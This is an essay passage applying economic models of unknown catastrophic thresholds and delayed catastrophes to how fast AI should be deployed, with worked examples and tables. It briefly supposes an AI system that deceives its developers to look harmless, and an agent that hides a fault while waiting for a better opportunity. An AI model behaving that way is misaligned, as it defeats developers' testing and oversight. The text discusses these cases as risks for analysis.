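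Economists have also found reasons to advance gradually even when waiting provides no new information. One is adjustment costs. If building data centers in a hurry costs much more than building them steadily, a developer should spread the work out, though this would be true even without any danger. Another is that overshooting may do more harm than stopping short. As Diekert explains, Rob's firms expand step by step because building more capacity than the market needs costs far more than building too little several times. In Diekert's own model, repeated steps become worthwhile only if going further past the threshold makes the outcome sufficiently worse.

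None of these papers is about AI, but overshooting might matter there too. If a society moves from 0 to 0.5 in one step and crosses the threshold, it ends up 0.25 beyond it on average. With steps of 0.1, the average overshoot is 0.05. In the earlier example of AI systems that copy themselves, if each copy produces 1.05 new ones per round, the number of copies doubles about every 14 rounds. If each produces 2, it doubles every round. Defenders would have a much better chance in the first case. This is an argument for small steps, but only if developers notice the crossing and stop before the next step.

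### When a society has already gone too far

Suppose the society with d = 0.5, which should stop at 0.25, has already reached 0.4 without a catastrophe, perhaps because it misjudged the danger or an earlier government was less careful. It should stay at 0.4. Going further isn't worth the risk, and going back would give up benefits without making anyone safer, because 0.4 has turned out to be safe.

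Returning to a lower level makes sense only if the current level is too high for some other reason. With the smooth harm from the first section, the net benefit is x − x² a year, which is highest at x = 0.5. If the threshold is still uniform and d = 0, the stopping rule gives 1 − 2x = x, so the stopping level is one third. A society that starts at 0.2 should advance to one third. A society at 0.4 should stay there, and a society at 0.7 should return to 0.5 because of the smooth harm. A society already at any level from one third to one half has no reason to move.

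Tsur and Zemel first found this pattern in 1994, and Liski and Salanié prove it under weaker assumptions. *Accounting for global warming risks* (Tsur and Zemel, 1996) applies it to greenhouse gases. Within the interval, emissions should equal the amount nature removes, which keeps the concentration constant. If policymakers ignore the risk of a catastrophe, the interval shrinks to a single level, and the best policy brings the concentration to that level from any starting point.

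Two societies with the same values and the same original beliefs can therefore be right to stay at different levels, because one of them was reckless and lucky. So a regulator who thinks AI developers have gone too far has good reason to forbid the next advance, but needs a further reason to reverse the last one. Disapproving of how developers reached a level isn't enough, but state risk or a catastrophe that takes time to appear could be.

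### A climate model with an unknown threshold

The examples so far allow a society to jump to any level, but the climate can't do that. Lemoine and Traeger (2014), in *Watch your step*, put an unknown threshold into a numerical model of the climate and the economy. Crossing it abruptly and irreversibly changes how the climate system works. The policymaker learns by watching how the system responds in each period. If warming reaches a new high and the system hasn't tipped, the threshold must be higher still. The model finds the best policy in each period, given that later policy will depend on what the policymaker has learned by then.

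The possibility of tipping raises the best carbon tax by an amount that grows over time. The likely reason, given the stopping rule, is that as the world warms without tipping, the remaining probability is concentrated on a shorter range of temperatures, so the next fraction of a degree becomes more dangerous. A growing economy also has more to lose. Over the long run, the higher tax lowers the best level of peak warming by up to 0.5°C.

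That change is fairly modest compared with the first worked example, in which an unknown threshold cuts the best level from 1 to 0.5 even when d = 0. Part of the difference is probably that the catastrophe in the worked example ends all the benefits, while in Lemoine and Traeger's model people go on living in the altered climate and adjust their policy to it. The harm from tipping is then whatever they lose despite adjusting. The best policy before tipping also depends on which kind of change they expect, so knowing that there is a threshold isn't enough to set the tax. For AI, it would similarly matter whether people could still respond after the crossing.

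The policymaker in the climate model learns over many periods, whereas the one in Diekert's model advances only once. Diekert attributes this to two features of the climate model. Damage increases the further the world goes past the threshold, and capital takes time to build up, which limits how much can change in one period. The slow build-up of capital makes learning gradual even if nobody wants it to be. AI development has a similar constraint because new chips and data centers take time to build, so a gradual rise in AI capability is not evidence that anyone is being careful.

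*Economics of tipping the climate dominoes* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2016) later extended the analysis to three tipping points that change each other's probability. AI could easily have several thresholds too, such as one for cyberattacks and another for loss of control. Passing safely through the range where one might lie would not show that the others are far away.

### Which AI harms would show at once

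A developer can use the classical model for AI only if they can treat the absence of a catastrophe as proof of safety. This is fairly reasonable for some harms. If an AI system that manages a power grid causes a blackout, people notice within seconds, although engineers may need longer to find the cause. A cyberattack that shuts down hospitals or payment systems is also hard to miss, and so is a war that starts because an AI system gave a false warning of an attack.

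Other harms can stay hidden for a long time. Thieves who copy a model have no reason to announce it. A group that uses AI to design a pathogen may need months or years to produce it, and even after an outbreak, investigators might not discover that AI was involved. An AI system that deceives its developers would try to look harmless. The "creeping" loss of control that Stix and colleagues describe can also go unnoticed.

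The model also assumes that crossing the threshold is irreversible, which excludes some immediate AI harms. Engineers can usually restore power after a blackout, for example, so society can learn from it and try again. A nuclear war would be both immediate and irreversible, and software that spreads faster than defenders can delete it might be too. The stopping rule is a reasonable starting point for these harms, provided someone can estimate the hazard.

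Even then, a safe record covers only what people have tried. A week of use by a thousand testers doesn't show that a model is safe for a hundred million users, or safe with access to a bank's computers. The number x combines all of these differences, so a developer that raises a model's capability while keeping it in the laboratory has tested much less than one might assume from x.

Diekert's threshold also never moves, but the threshold for AI could. Criminals may find new uses for a model that has been available for a year, or defenders may fix the weaknesses it could have exploited. If the threshold can fall, staying at a level that was safe before carries risk, so the argument for never going back fails.

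Even a small share of silent crossings weakens the inference from survival. Suppose a fifth of all crossings would show no immediate sign. With the uniform prior, if a developer has reached 0.5 and noticed nothing, there is still a one-in-six chance that it has already crossed the threshold.

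## Why speed matters when a crossing shows only later

The stopping rule relies on the assumption that a level is safe once a developer has reached it without a catastrophe. Liski and Salanié drop that assumption. In their model, crossing the threshold triggers a catastrophe that occurs after a delay of unknown length, and nobody can observe the crossing. They compare this to skating on thin ice, which may still hold after the first crack forms. A skater who turns back in time will be closer to the shore when the ice breaks. Similarly, the world may already have passed the temperature that commits the Greenland ice sheet to melting.

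A developer with a clean record therefore has to ask how likely it is that its earlier advances have triggered a catastrophe that hasn't appeared yet. Liski and Salanié call this probability the legacy of the past. It depends on how far the developer has advanced and how recently it got there.

### How quickly a clean record becomes reassuring

Liski and Salanié assume an exponential delay, which means that a pending catastrophe has a constant hazard rate, α per year. The average delay is then 1/α years, and the chance that the catastrophe is still pending after t years is exp(−αt). If the legacy is π now and the developer tries nothing new, then after t years without a catastrophe it is

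π(t) = π·exp(−αt) / [1 − π + π·exp(−αt)]

Suppose the legacy, the chance that a catastrophe is already pending, is 20%, and pending catastrophes appear at a rate of 1 per year. A pending catastrophe then has a 13.5% chance of staying hidden for two years, so the chance that one is pending and stays hidden that long is 20% × 13.5%, or 2.7%. There is an 80% chance that nothing is pending. If two years pass without a catastrophe, the new legacy is 2.7/(2.7 + 80), or about 3.3%.

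How much quiet years reduce the legacy depends heavily on the delay. If the delay averages ten years, two quiet years reduce the legacy only from 20% to 17%. Someone who thinks averages of one year and ten years are equally likely should put the legacy at 10.7% after two quiet years and still at 7.1% after five, because quiet years mostly rule out crossings with short delays. For AI, nobody has a good estimate of α.

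Suppose again that the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Four developers advance to 0.5 at different speeds, and a crossing takes one year on average to show.

| Time taken to reach 0.5 | Chance of no catastrophe by then | Legacy on arrival | Legacy after two more quiet years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One jump | 100% | 50% | 11.9% |
| 1 year | 82% | 39% | 7.9% |
| 5 years | 60% | 17% | 2.6% |
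| 10 years | 55% | 9% | 1.3% |

As before, speed doesn't change the 50% chance of crossing the threshold. The slowest developer can trust its record more because a crossing would probably have led to a catastrophe during the climb, as it does in 45% of cases. Going slowly gives it better information once it is at 0.5, but that information is only useful if the developer can still act on it.

The legacy also can't exceed the prior probability that the threshold lies below the highest level tried so far, which is 50% here. So anyone who claims that a catastrophe is almost certainly on its way must have thought the levels already reached were very dangerous to begin with.

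### The two older approaches

Economists have mostly used one of two simpler approaches, and Liski and Salanié show that each corresponds to an extreme value of the legacy.

In hazard-rate models, the chance of catastrophe in the next period depends only on the current level, so nobody learns from having survived. Van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw, in *Climate Tipping and Economic Growth*, study a sudden loss of productivity that global warming brings closer. In their model, the best response is to put a price on carbon, which makes the shock less imminent, and to save extra capital to soften it. Most of the models that Polasky and colleagues review are hazard-rate models. Liski and Salanié interpret such models as assuming that someone has already triggered the catastrophe, so the legacy is always 1.

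The threshold models of Tsur and Zemel, Diekert, and Lemoine and Traeger are at the opposite extreme. They are the limit of Liski and Salanié's model as the delay approaches zero, so the legacy is always 0 until a catastrophe happens.

The two approaches are less alike than their shared use of a hazard rate suggests. In a threshold model, ten years at the same level without a catastrophe prove that the level is safe, whereas in a hazard-rate model they prove nothing.

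With a delay, the truth is usually in between. If the legacy is 20% and α is 1, the hazard rate starts at 20% a year and falls to 3.3% after two quiet years. The developer incurred this risk through earlier steps, though to an outsider it looks like state risk because the danger persists while the developer stands still. Returning to a lower level can reduce the damage but can't remove the risk.

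### Two benchmark levels

The best policy depends on two levels, QE and QD. QE is where a developer should stop if it knew that it hadn't triggered a catastrophe so far. QD is the level it should aim for if it knew that a catastrophe was on its way.

Let L(x) be the total loss if the catastrophe occurs while the developer is at level x, including the future benefits it would otherwise have kept. With B(x) as the yearly benefit, h(x) as the hazard rate per unit of progress and r as the discount rate, QE is the level at which

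B′(x)/r = [α/(α + r)]·h(x)·L(x)

This is the earlier stopping rule with one new factor, α/(α + r), which discounts the loss because it comes later. At a discount rate of 3%, the factor is 0.97 for an average delay of one year and 0.40 for fifty years. A longer delay therefore makes the expected loss from the next step look smaller, which raises the stopping level. In the simplest example, where B(x) = x and the catastrophe destroys only those benefits, the stopping level is 0.5 without a delay, 0.51 with an average delay of one year, 0.57 with ten years and 0.71 with fifty.

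QD is the level at which

B′(x)/r = [α/(α + r)]·L′(x)

The hazard rate of the threshold no longer matters, because the catastrophe is coming anyway. QD now depends on L′(x), the extra loss from being one unit higher when the catastrophe arrives. If the loss is the same at every level, being cautious has no benefit, and QD is as high as the best level in a world without catastrophes. QD is low if the loss rises steeply with the level.

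### When a higher legacy makes the best policy bolder

Liski and Salanié's first theorem covers the case in which QE is below QD and the developer starts below both. The best policy then never retreats. It advances to some level between QE and QD and stays there. If π is the legacy at the moment of stopping, the rule is

B′(x)/r = [α/(α + r)]·[(1 − π)·h(x)·L(x) + π·L′(x)]

The right-hand side is a weighted average of the two benchmark conditions. A higher legacy puts more weight on QD, which raises the stopping level.

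In the simplest example, the catastrophe destroys all the benefits of AI however far the developer has gone, so a developer who knew it was coming would go as far as possible to enjoy the benefits while they lasted. Suppose the delay averages ten years and the discount rate is 3%. A developer that has just jumped to 0.5 has a legacy of 50%, meaning a 50% chance that a catastrophe is already on its way, and should continue to 0.65. A developer that has been at 0.5 long enough for its legacy to fall nearly to zero should go only to about 0.58, because its current position is probably safe and going further would put that at risk.

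Liski and Salanié call this fatalism. They find the same pattern in a pandemic model where too many infections may make the health system collapse. When the planner puts a high weight on the economy, QE is 50 infections and QD is 110 (in the model's units), and the planner starts at 32. The higher the legacy at the start, the more infections the planner eventually tolerates. In a similar model of a carbon budget, if the legacy is above a critical level, the best policy is never to stop emitting, which makes the catastrophe certain.

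In both examples the planner also advances at full speed until the stopping point. So a delay between crossing and catastrophe can make a slow approach optimal only if the planner can use what it learns from time passing without a catastrophe.

### When it calls for a retreat

The second theorem covers the opposite case, in which QD is below QE because the loss depends strongly on the level at the time of the catastrophe. Suppose the catastrophe ends all benefits and also does damage of 10x², which equals ten years of full benefits at x = 1. With the same uniform threshold and 3% discount rate, and an average delay of one year, QE is 0.47 and QD is 0.05.

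A developer at level 0.5 discovers it has been moving too fast and estimates its legacy at 20%. Staying at level x brings x a year in benefits and 0.2·10x² a year in expected damage. These are equal at 0.5, and benefits exceed expected damage by the most at 0.25. The developer should therefore halve its level, assuming it can do so quickly and at no extra cost.

As time passes without a catastrophe, the legacy falls and the best level rises. After about ten months the legacy is 10%, and the best level is 0.5 again. The developer should return to 0.5 but go no further, because 0.5 is already above QE. If its legacy had been 50%, it should have retreated to 0.1, and the return to 0.5 would have taken about 26 months. Here a higher legacy makes the best policy temporarily more cautious but doesn't change the final level.

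Liski and Salanié prove this more generally. The best policy ends at QE, or at the highest level already tried if that is above QE, provided the policy doesn't make the catastrophe certain and stays below the level that would be best without a catastrophe. In their pandemic example, a planner who cares more about preventing deaths starts with 230 infections, imposes a complete lockdown, and relaxes it as the legacy falls, until infections are back at 230. The lockdown is still useful because fewer people are infected during the months when a collapse is most likely.

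A halt followed by a resumption therefore doesn't necessarily show indecision. In *Climate risks, tipping points and emission reduction*, Tankov and De Angelis similarly find that when people can detect a crossing only through noisy measurements, the best climate policy alternates between strong and weak phases as the perceived likelihood of a crossing changes.

Liski and Salanié suggest that different beliefs about the legacy could explain why Sweden was lenient during Covid-19 while Finland and Norway suppressed the virus early. Sweden's state epidemiologist, Anders Tegnell, considered the virus essentially uncontainable, which resembles a belief in a high legacy. Finland and Norway acted as if they could still prevent the worst. The explanation is plausible, but it was constructed afterwards and fits poorly with the second theorem, which prescribes suppression followed by release when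 the legacy is high, not low. The countries may also simply have disagreed about how much a lockdown would achieve.

### Choosing the pace directly

Guillouet and Martimort (2026), in *Acting in the Darkness*, model benefits that come from the pace itself, as they do from burning fuel. In their numerical example, a pace of v brings 2v − v²/2 per period, so someone who ignored the future would choose v = 2. Past advances add up to a level that never falls. Once that level passes the threshold, catastrophe strikes at a constant rate and ends all benefits. As in Liski and Salanié's model, nobody notices the crossing.

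Three effects determine the best pace. The first is the irreversibility effect. While the threshold may still be ahead, every advance permanently uses up some of the remaining safe distance, so the decision-maker should go more slowly than 2. This holds even if everyone knows where the threshold is.

The second, which they call pseudo-learning, comes from surviving. Each period without a catastrophe makes it more likely that the threshold is still ahead, which gives the decision-maker more reason to be cautious about approaching it. The learning is "pseudo" because no signal about the threshold ever arrives. Guillouet and Martimort (2026) add in a short companion paper, *Institutional Design For Environmental Acts*, that a slower pace leaves more time for a catastrophe to appear before the decision-maker reaches any given level, so survival up to that level is stronger evidence that the threshold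 is still ahead.

The third is the end-of-support effect. Suppose people know the highest level at which the threshold could lie. When they are close to that level, they have almost certainly crossed the threshold already, so caution has little benefit and the pace should rise again.

The example has a threshold at either 0 or 10. If it is at 0, the danger has been present from the start. The table compares a decision-maker who initially thinks it 90% likely that the threshold is at 0 with one who knows that it is at 10. The discount rate is 1% per period, and the rate of catastrophe after a crossing is 1 per period.

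| Periods without a catastrophe | Probability that the threshold was at 0 | Best pace when uncertain | Best pace when the threshold is known to be at 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 90% | 1.85 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 55% | 1.31 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 5.7% | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.04% | 0.34 | 0.45 |

At first, the uncertain decision-maker goes about three times as fast as the other, because holding back would help only in the 10% of cases where the threshold is still ahead. After about 4.9 periods, the uncertain decision-maker becomes the slower of the two, because it is now nearly sure that the threshold is at 10 and has already used up more of the distance to it. Uncertainty therefore speeds up early actions and slows later ones. The uncertain decision-maker reaches 10 after 18.3 periods and the other after 24.7, and each then returns to a pace of 2.

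In this example, the end-of-support effect raises the pace just before 10 by only about one millionth. The effect is much larger if the threshold could lie anywhere in a range, because the probability of having crossed it then rises toward 100% as the decision-maker nears the top of the range. The best pace just below the top then approaches 2, compared with about 0.2 if a crossing showed at once.

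Fearing that the threshold is close and fearing that it has already been crossed can point to opposite policies. The 90% chance of an early crossing raises the initial pace. Guillouet and Martimort also consider someone who starts out certain of not having crossed the threshold. Under some technical conditions, a small shift in that person's beliefs towards a nearer threshold lowers the initial pace.

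In the companion paper's model, successive decision-makers ignore the evidence from past survival. Each takes office with the same prior and in most cases sets too fast a pace at the start. If they are too fatalistic and overestimate the chance that they have already crossed the threshold, a temporary cap on early actions improves the outcome, at least when the highest possible threshold is either close or far away. If they are overconfident and underestimate that chance, a minimum pace may be better.

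### What would have to be true of AI

None of these economists writes about AI, so matching their results to AI harms is an extrapolation.

The bolder policy is justified only if nobody can stop the catastrophe once it is on its way, and if it does about the same damage however widely AI is deployed when it arrives. Stolen models could fit. If a hostile group is already using a stolen copy to make a pathogen, a developer that withdraws its own products gives up their benefits without slowing the group down. Human extinction would fit too, because it would be equally complete at any level of deployment. Even in these cases, the result isn't a reason to give up, because people in the model can respond only by changing the level of deployment, whereas governments could also stockpile vaccines or track down the thieves. If a slower pace gave them time to stop the catastrophe, the argument for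 the bolder policy would fail.

The retreat requires that damage depend on how much is exposed when the catastrophe happens. Suppose a company has quickly given AI agents access to thousands of customers' computers and then suspects that the agents have a hidden fault. The damage would depend on how many computers the agents could reach when the fault appeared. Restricting the agents' access and then restoring it gradually resembles the policy in the second theorem.

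In Liski and Salanié's model, a pending catastrophe is just as likely to appear after a retreat as before it, so quiet months at a low level are good evidence that none is pending. But an AI agent that has lost its access can't reveal what it would do with it, and one that was waiting for a better opportunity would keep waiting. The developer would learn very little from the quiet months, and would need tests that could expose the fault before it restored access.

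Guillouet and Martimort's results need stronger assumptions. One is that benefits come from advancing AI capabilities rather than from the level already reached. This is doubtful, because people can keep using an existing model even if nobody builds a better one. Another is that going further past the threshold leaves the danger unchanged. If more capable models would make the catastrophe more likely, developers would have a reason for restraint even after a crossing. And nobody can name a capability level by which AI must have crossed the threshold, so there is little basis for speeding up at the end.

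Pauses as short as those of 2026 don't achieve much by themselves. With a legacy of 20% and an average delay of one year, OpenAI's 11-day halt would have lowered the legacy to 19.5%, and Anthropic's six-week delay to 18.2%. If those pauses made anyone much safer, it was because of the work people did during them.

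## Whether doubt about the threshold gives several best policies, or more caution

Each model so far had one best level or pace of deployment. But in the first worked example, expected value rose to a peak, dipped, and rose again toward full deployment. If the two high points are equal, two very different policies are equally good.

### When two policies tie

This example again uses V(x) = x − D·F(x), but the threshold now follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, so about two thirds of the probability lies between 0.4 and 0.6. A developer who crosses the threshold loses D once and keeps the benefits of level x, so the catastrophe does serious but finite harm, and society survives it.

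At the cautious peak, the next step's expected harm equals its benefit. This means D·f(x) = 1, where D is the loss from crossing the threshold and f is the threshold's probability density. With D = 0.7, the peak is at x = 0.36. The chance of having crossed the threshold is then 7.6%, and the policy is worth 0.304. Full deployment almost certainly crosses the threshold and is worth 1 − D, or 0.300. The two policies are worth the same when D = 0.696.

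The best policy switches at the tie. With a loss of 0.65, full deployment is better (an expected value of 0.35 against 0.31), and with a loss of 0.75, stopping early is better (0.30 against 0.25). The cautious peak barely moves. A compromise between two people who disagree would be worse than either policy. Halfway between the two, at 0.68, expected value is only 0.01, because the developer has almost certainly triggered the catastrophe and has collected only two thirds of the benefits.

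Surprisingly, risk aversion breaks the tie in favor of full deployment. Full deployment gives 0.304 practically for certain, while the cautious policy has an 8% chance of ending at −0.34. Full deployment carries so little risk because the catastrophe is certain and the harm it does is known. Uncertainty about D favors the cautious policy instead, because full deployment is exposed to all of that uncertainty.

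Ties can also depend on where a developer starts. Lemoine and Traeger (2012), in *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change*, describe Skiba points, which economists know from models without randomness. A Skiba point is a starting position from which two paths are equally good. The best path tips the system into a new state if it starts on one side of this point, but not if it starts on the other.

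The example has a Skiba point at about 0.43 if D = 0.75, crossing the threshold gives no sign, and developers can't return to a lower level. A developer starting from zero should stop at 0.35. A developer already at 0.42 should stay there, because staying is worth 0.26 and full deployment is worth 0.25. At 0.44, staying is worth 0.23, so the developer should deploy fully. If crossing the threshold had immediate visible effects, the Skiba point would disappear, because a developer who reached 0.44 without seeing them would know that level was safe.

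Polasky and colleagues can't rule out something similar in their model of a fishery, where there may be two stock sizes at which it is best to settle. If the stock is below a dividing point between them, the manager should fish it down to the smaller size, and if it is above, let it grow to the larger one. In Tsur and Zemel's interval of resting points, by contrast, each starting level has only one best policy.

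Two policies tie exactly only by coincidence, and when they nearly tie, choosing the wrong one loses little by the developer's own standards. Ties matter when the loss, D, is poorly known. Suppose a developer can't tell whether D is 0.5 or 1. If it stops early and D is 0.5, it gives up 0.18. If it deploys everything and D is 1, it gives up 0.29 and can't undo the mistake.

For someone who is sure that a threshold exists, and that crossing it would do more harm than AI could ever do good, the policies are far from tied. But the probability that a threshold exists also matters, as it does for the stopping rule. If that probability is 10%, the tie occurs at a loss of about 7, or seven times the whole benefit of AI.

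### When more doubt means less caution

The table below keeps the best guess at 0.5 and varies its uncertainty. In each of the three cases, a developer that knew the threshold was at 0.5 would go to exactly 0.5. The last column covers a catastrophe that ends all the benefits of AI, and gives the same answer as the earlier stopping rule with d = 0.

| Standard deviation | Best level, D = 0.9 | Chance of crossing at that level | Best level, D = 2 | Best level if crossing ends all benefits |
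| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 0.40 | 2.4% | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| 0.1 | 0.34 | 5.5% | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| 0.2 | 0.28 | 14% | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 95% | 0.08 | 0.44 |

With D = 0.9, a little doubt makes the best policy more cautious, because levels that seemed safe now look dangerous. But at a standard deviation of about 0.24, the best level jumps to 1. With a standard deviation of 0.2, going from 0.28 to 1 would add 0.72 in benefits and 0.77 in expected losses. With 0.3, going from the cautious peak at 0.32 to 1 adds 0.68 in benefits and 0.61 in expected losses. With that much doubt, the threshold could be almost anywhere, including below 0.32 or above 1, so holding back reduces expected losses by less for each unit of benefit given up.

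This result favours full deployment only if crossing the threshold does finite harm, smaller than the whole benefit of AI, and the benefits continue afterwards. With D = 2, more doubt means more caution throughout the table. If crossing ends all benefits, the best level hardly changes. If the expected loss is unbounded, the formula gives no answer. The exact point of the jump is also sensitive to the tails of the distribution. At a standard deviation of 0.3, nearly 5% of the probability lies below 0 and nearly 5% lies above 1. Without these tails, full deployment is still best, but only narrowly (0.100 against 0.097).

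Brozović and Schlenker (2007), in *Resilience, Uncertainty, and the Role of Economics in Ecosystem Management*, find the same rise and fall of caution in a model of a polluted ecosystem such as a lake. Each year, some of the old pollution remains, people add more, and nature adds or removes a random amount. If the total passes a threshold, the lake releases extra pollution of its own, but it can recover. People benefit from polluting but suffer from the accumulated pollution.

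Brozović and Schlenker measure caution by how far the manager keeps expected pollution below the level that would be best if the state of the lake were certain. Write g for the gap between planned pollution and the threshold, and σ for the standard deviation of nature's contribution. In the simplest case, caution is proportional to

φ(g/σ)/σ

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve. Suppose the gap is 1 and stays there, although in the full model the manager chooses it. The expression is 0.0005 for σ = 0.25, 0.11 for 0.5, 0.24 for 1, 0.18 for 2 and 0.10 for 4. Caution is greatest when a typical random shock is about as large as the gap. If shocks are much smaller, the lake is safe anyway, and if they are much larger, the manager has hardly any influence on what happens.

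The model's second result is closer to the AI problem, since the manager doesn't know where the threshold is. As doubt about its location grows, caution can again rise and then fall. A manager who thinks the threshold could be almost anywhere gains little from a large cut in pollution.

Earlier economists had mostly concluded that more uncertainty about a reversible threshold calls for more caution, or makes no difference. Brozović and Schlenker attribute part of the disagreement to the kind of harm being modelled. In Tsur and Zemel's models, crossing the threshold brings a one-off penalty, so more uncertainty always means more risk. In the lake model, a large random shock can also move the system back into its good state. Brozović and Schlenker also found traces of the same rise and fall in caution in two earlier numerical studies, one of which didn't report it, while the other took it for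 a numerical error.

They also argue that the lake in Peterson, Carpenter and Brock's model collapses periodically because the model doesn't allow the manager to recognize that there is a threshold. In their own model, a manager who suspects a threshold takes some precautions even without knowing where it is. They expect an irreversible threshold to justify even more caution, but they don't model one.

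The climate model of Lemoine and Traeger does have an irreversible threshold, and more doubt about where it lies also seems to weaken the case for action. The model treats the threshold as equally likely to be at any temperature between the highest one reached so far and an upper limit. With a limit of 3°C, the most severe tipping points raise the best carbon tax for 2015 from about $10 to as much as $16.50 per ton of CO₂. As the limit rises toward 9°C, the tax falls back toward $10. But raising the limit also moves the average threshold from 1.9°C to 4.9°C. Some of the fall in the tax must therefore come from expecting the threshold to be farther away, which makes the result weaker evidence about the effect of doubt.

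This pattern can explain why people who share values disagree about policy. The published version of the lake paper, *Optimal management of an ecosystem with an unknown threshold* (2011), notes that until they know more, some regulators want to cut pollution immediately and others want to avoid costly cuts. Both can be right given their own beliefs, even if they agree about the goals and how the ecosystem works. In the table, if two developers have the same best guess and the same loss of 0.9, the one with a standard deviation of 0.2 should stop at 0.28 and the one with a standard deviation of 0.3 should stop at 1. They differ only in how uncertain they are about the threshold, so arguing about how bad a catastrophe would be won't settle their disagreement.

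### Comparing beliefs by hazard rate

"More doubt" is an imprecise description of a belief, because spreading out the probability makes some levels look more dangerous and others less so. If a developer would notice a crossing at once, the relevant quantity is the hazard rate h(x), as in the stopping rule.

With a standard deviation of 0.1, the hazard rate is 0.55 at level 0.3 and 8.0 at level 0.5. With a standard deviation of 0.2, it is 1.4 at level 0.3 and 4.0 at level 0.5. The wider distribution has a higher hazard rate below about 0.39 and a lower one above it, so the same increase in doubt is a reason for more caution at 0.3 and less caution at 0.5.

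Guillouet and Martimort compare beliefs that differ in a cleaner way. They raise the hazard rate by the same small amount, ε, at every level. If F is the original distribution, the new one is

F_ε(x) = 1 − e^(−εx)·[1 − F(x)]

One can read this as adding a second, independent threshold with a constant hazard rate of ε, where the catastrophe happens at whichever threshold comes first. This is the shift toward a nearer threshold that lowered the best initial pace in their model, where nobody notices a crossing.

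The result covers only the start of the path, and Guillouet and Martimort haven't found general assumptions about the threshold that guarantee the technical conditions the result requires.

The stopping rule for crossings that are immediately apparent gives a similar result without those conditions. The stopping level is 0.5 when d = 0 and the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Adding a second danger with ε = 1 changes the rule to 1/(1 − x) + 1 = 1/x, which lowers the stopping level to 0.38.

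This suggests that bad news about AI doesn't always justify more caution. Discovering a new way for AI to cause a catastrophe does, because it raises the hazard rate. But if researchers find that an old estimate of a threshold was much less reliable than they thought, the best response could be more or less caution, depending on the current level.

### The kind of catastrophe

How much caution is best also depends on what crossing the threshold does. Polasky and colleagues study a fishery, where caution means leaving more fish in the water. They compare a disaster in which the fish die out with one in which they survive but reproduce more slowly. For each, the chance of disaster is either beyond the manager's control or higher when there are fewer fish.

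The table gives the best stock size for each of the four combinations at a discount rate of 3%. The calculations use their formulas, with hazard rates made up for illustration. With no danger, the best stock would be 0.485 times the largest stock the fishery can support.

| What the disaster does | Manager can't affect the risk | Fewer fish mean a higher risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fish die out | 0.435 (less caution) | 0.69 or 0.45 (depends on the risk) |
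| Fish reproduce more slowly | 0.485 (no change) | 0.53 (more caution) |

If the fish may die out whatever the manager does, there is less reason to leave them in the water. If the disaster would only slow their growth, any fish left in the water would survive it. When the manager can't affect the risk of this milder disaster, the policy can wait to change until it happens, because changing it earlier would sacrifice income without preventing anything. If fishing less does lower that risk, caution is clearly best.

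The remaining case is the one most like an existential catastrophe, and the answer there is ambiguous. Write G(s) for the yearly natural growth of a stock of size s, and λ(s) for the hazard rate. The best stock satisfies

G′(s) = r + λ(s) + λ′(s)·G(s)/[r + λ(s)]

The second term, λ, is the extra discounting, or impatience, that any hazard of total collapse adds. The last term is negative because more fish mean less risk, and it favors caution. When the hazard rate is 0.2·(1 − s), which falls steeply as the stock grows, the last term has the larger effect and the best stock is 0.69. When the rate is 0.11 − 0.02·s, which hardly depends on the stock, λ has the larger effect and the best stock is 0.45.

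Total collapse gives a weaker case for caution than slower growth because the formula values a dead fishery at zero and counts no harm beyond the loss of the fish. If the collapse caused further harm H, measured in the same units as the catch, the G(s) in the last term would become G(s) + rH, and the case for caution would strengthen as H increased. In the example with the weak link between stock and risk, the net effect is more caution once H exceeds about 1.6 times the value of the whole fishery.

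Applying this to AI is an extrapolation. A developer that holds back leaves benefits for later, much as the manager leaves fish in the water, and a catastrophe could destroy either. Holding back has little point if the catastrophe would happen regardless. If it makes the catastrophe less likely, the case for caution depends on how much less likely, and on what people would lose besides the benefits of AI. In human extinction, people would lose far more than those benefits, so the ambiguity is probably less important for AI than for fish.

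### The case for waiting

Another argument for caution is that a developer can deploy later but can't undo a catastrophe. Guillouet and Martimort trace this idea to Arrow and Fisher (1974) and Henry (1974), who found that keeping options open has a value of its own when a decision is irreversible and its consequences are uncertain.

In the example with a standard deviation of 0.1, suppose the loss D is equally likely to be 0.1 or 1.1, so that its average is 0.6. If the developer will never learn which value is correct, it should deploy everything, because that is worth 0.40, compared with 0.31 at the cautious peak. But if researchers will soon find out, it should first deploy only to 0.33, the best level if D is 1.1. If D turns out to be 0.1, it can then continue to 1. This plan is worth 0.59, ignoring the delay.

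Although the danger is otherwise the same, the prospect of learning changes the best first move from full deployment to a third of that. At a discount rate of 3%, waiting is better than full deployment at once if the answer arrives within about 36 years. At a rate of 20%, which might suit a company that fears losing its market, the limit is about 6 years.

The argument holds only if information arrives in time, whether or not the developer keeps deploying. Guillouet and Martimort point out that the older literature takes the arrival of information as given, but people's own actions often determine what they learn. If nobody can learn the size of the loss without deploying further, waiting has no such value.

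The first step also has to be hard to reverse. If a developer could cancel it later without loss, expecting to know more next year wouldn't change the level it chooses today. Guillouet and Martimort, citing a 2006 paper by Karp and Zhang, note that better information in the future can even justify more pollution now.

These limits matter for the precautionary principle, which appears in treaties and some national laws. Gollier and Treich's version, in *Precautionary principle*, is that the prospect of scientific progress shouldn't justify delaying preventive measures. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) looked for an economic basis for this in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*. In their model, people use a good that may do damage later, while scientists gradually learn how severe the damage will be. They find that this learning can be a reason to start prevention earlier, although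 Polasky and colleagues describe the conditions for this as "rather limited".

In a separate chapter, Gollier and Treich are skeptical of the general rule that more uncertainty calls for more flexibility. The rule fits the irreversibility argument, but they say its economic basis is weak because other effects interfere. For example, people who face a more uncertain future may want to save more for it, but holding back a profitable technology leaves society with less to save.

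Prevention can be irreversible too. In *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty*, Sims and Finnoff (2016) weigh irreversible environmental damage, which favors acting early, against money spent on protection that a society can't recover, which favors waiting. They describe the reason to wait as often the stronger one, and they reexamine this finding for a tipping point. In another summary of the work, Sims adds that a government may find a policy politically hard to drop once it is in place.

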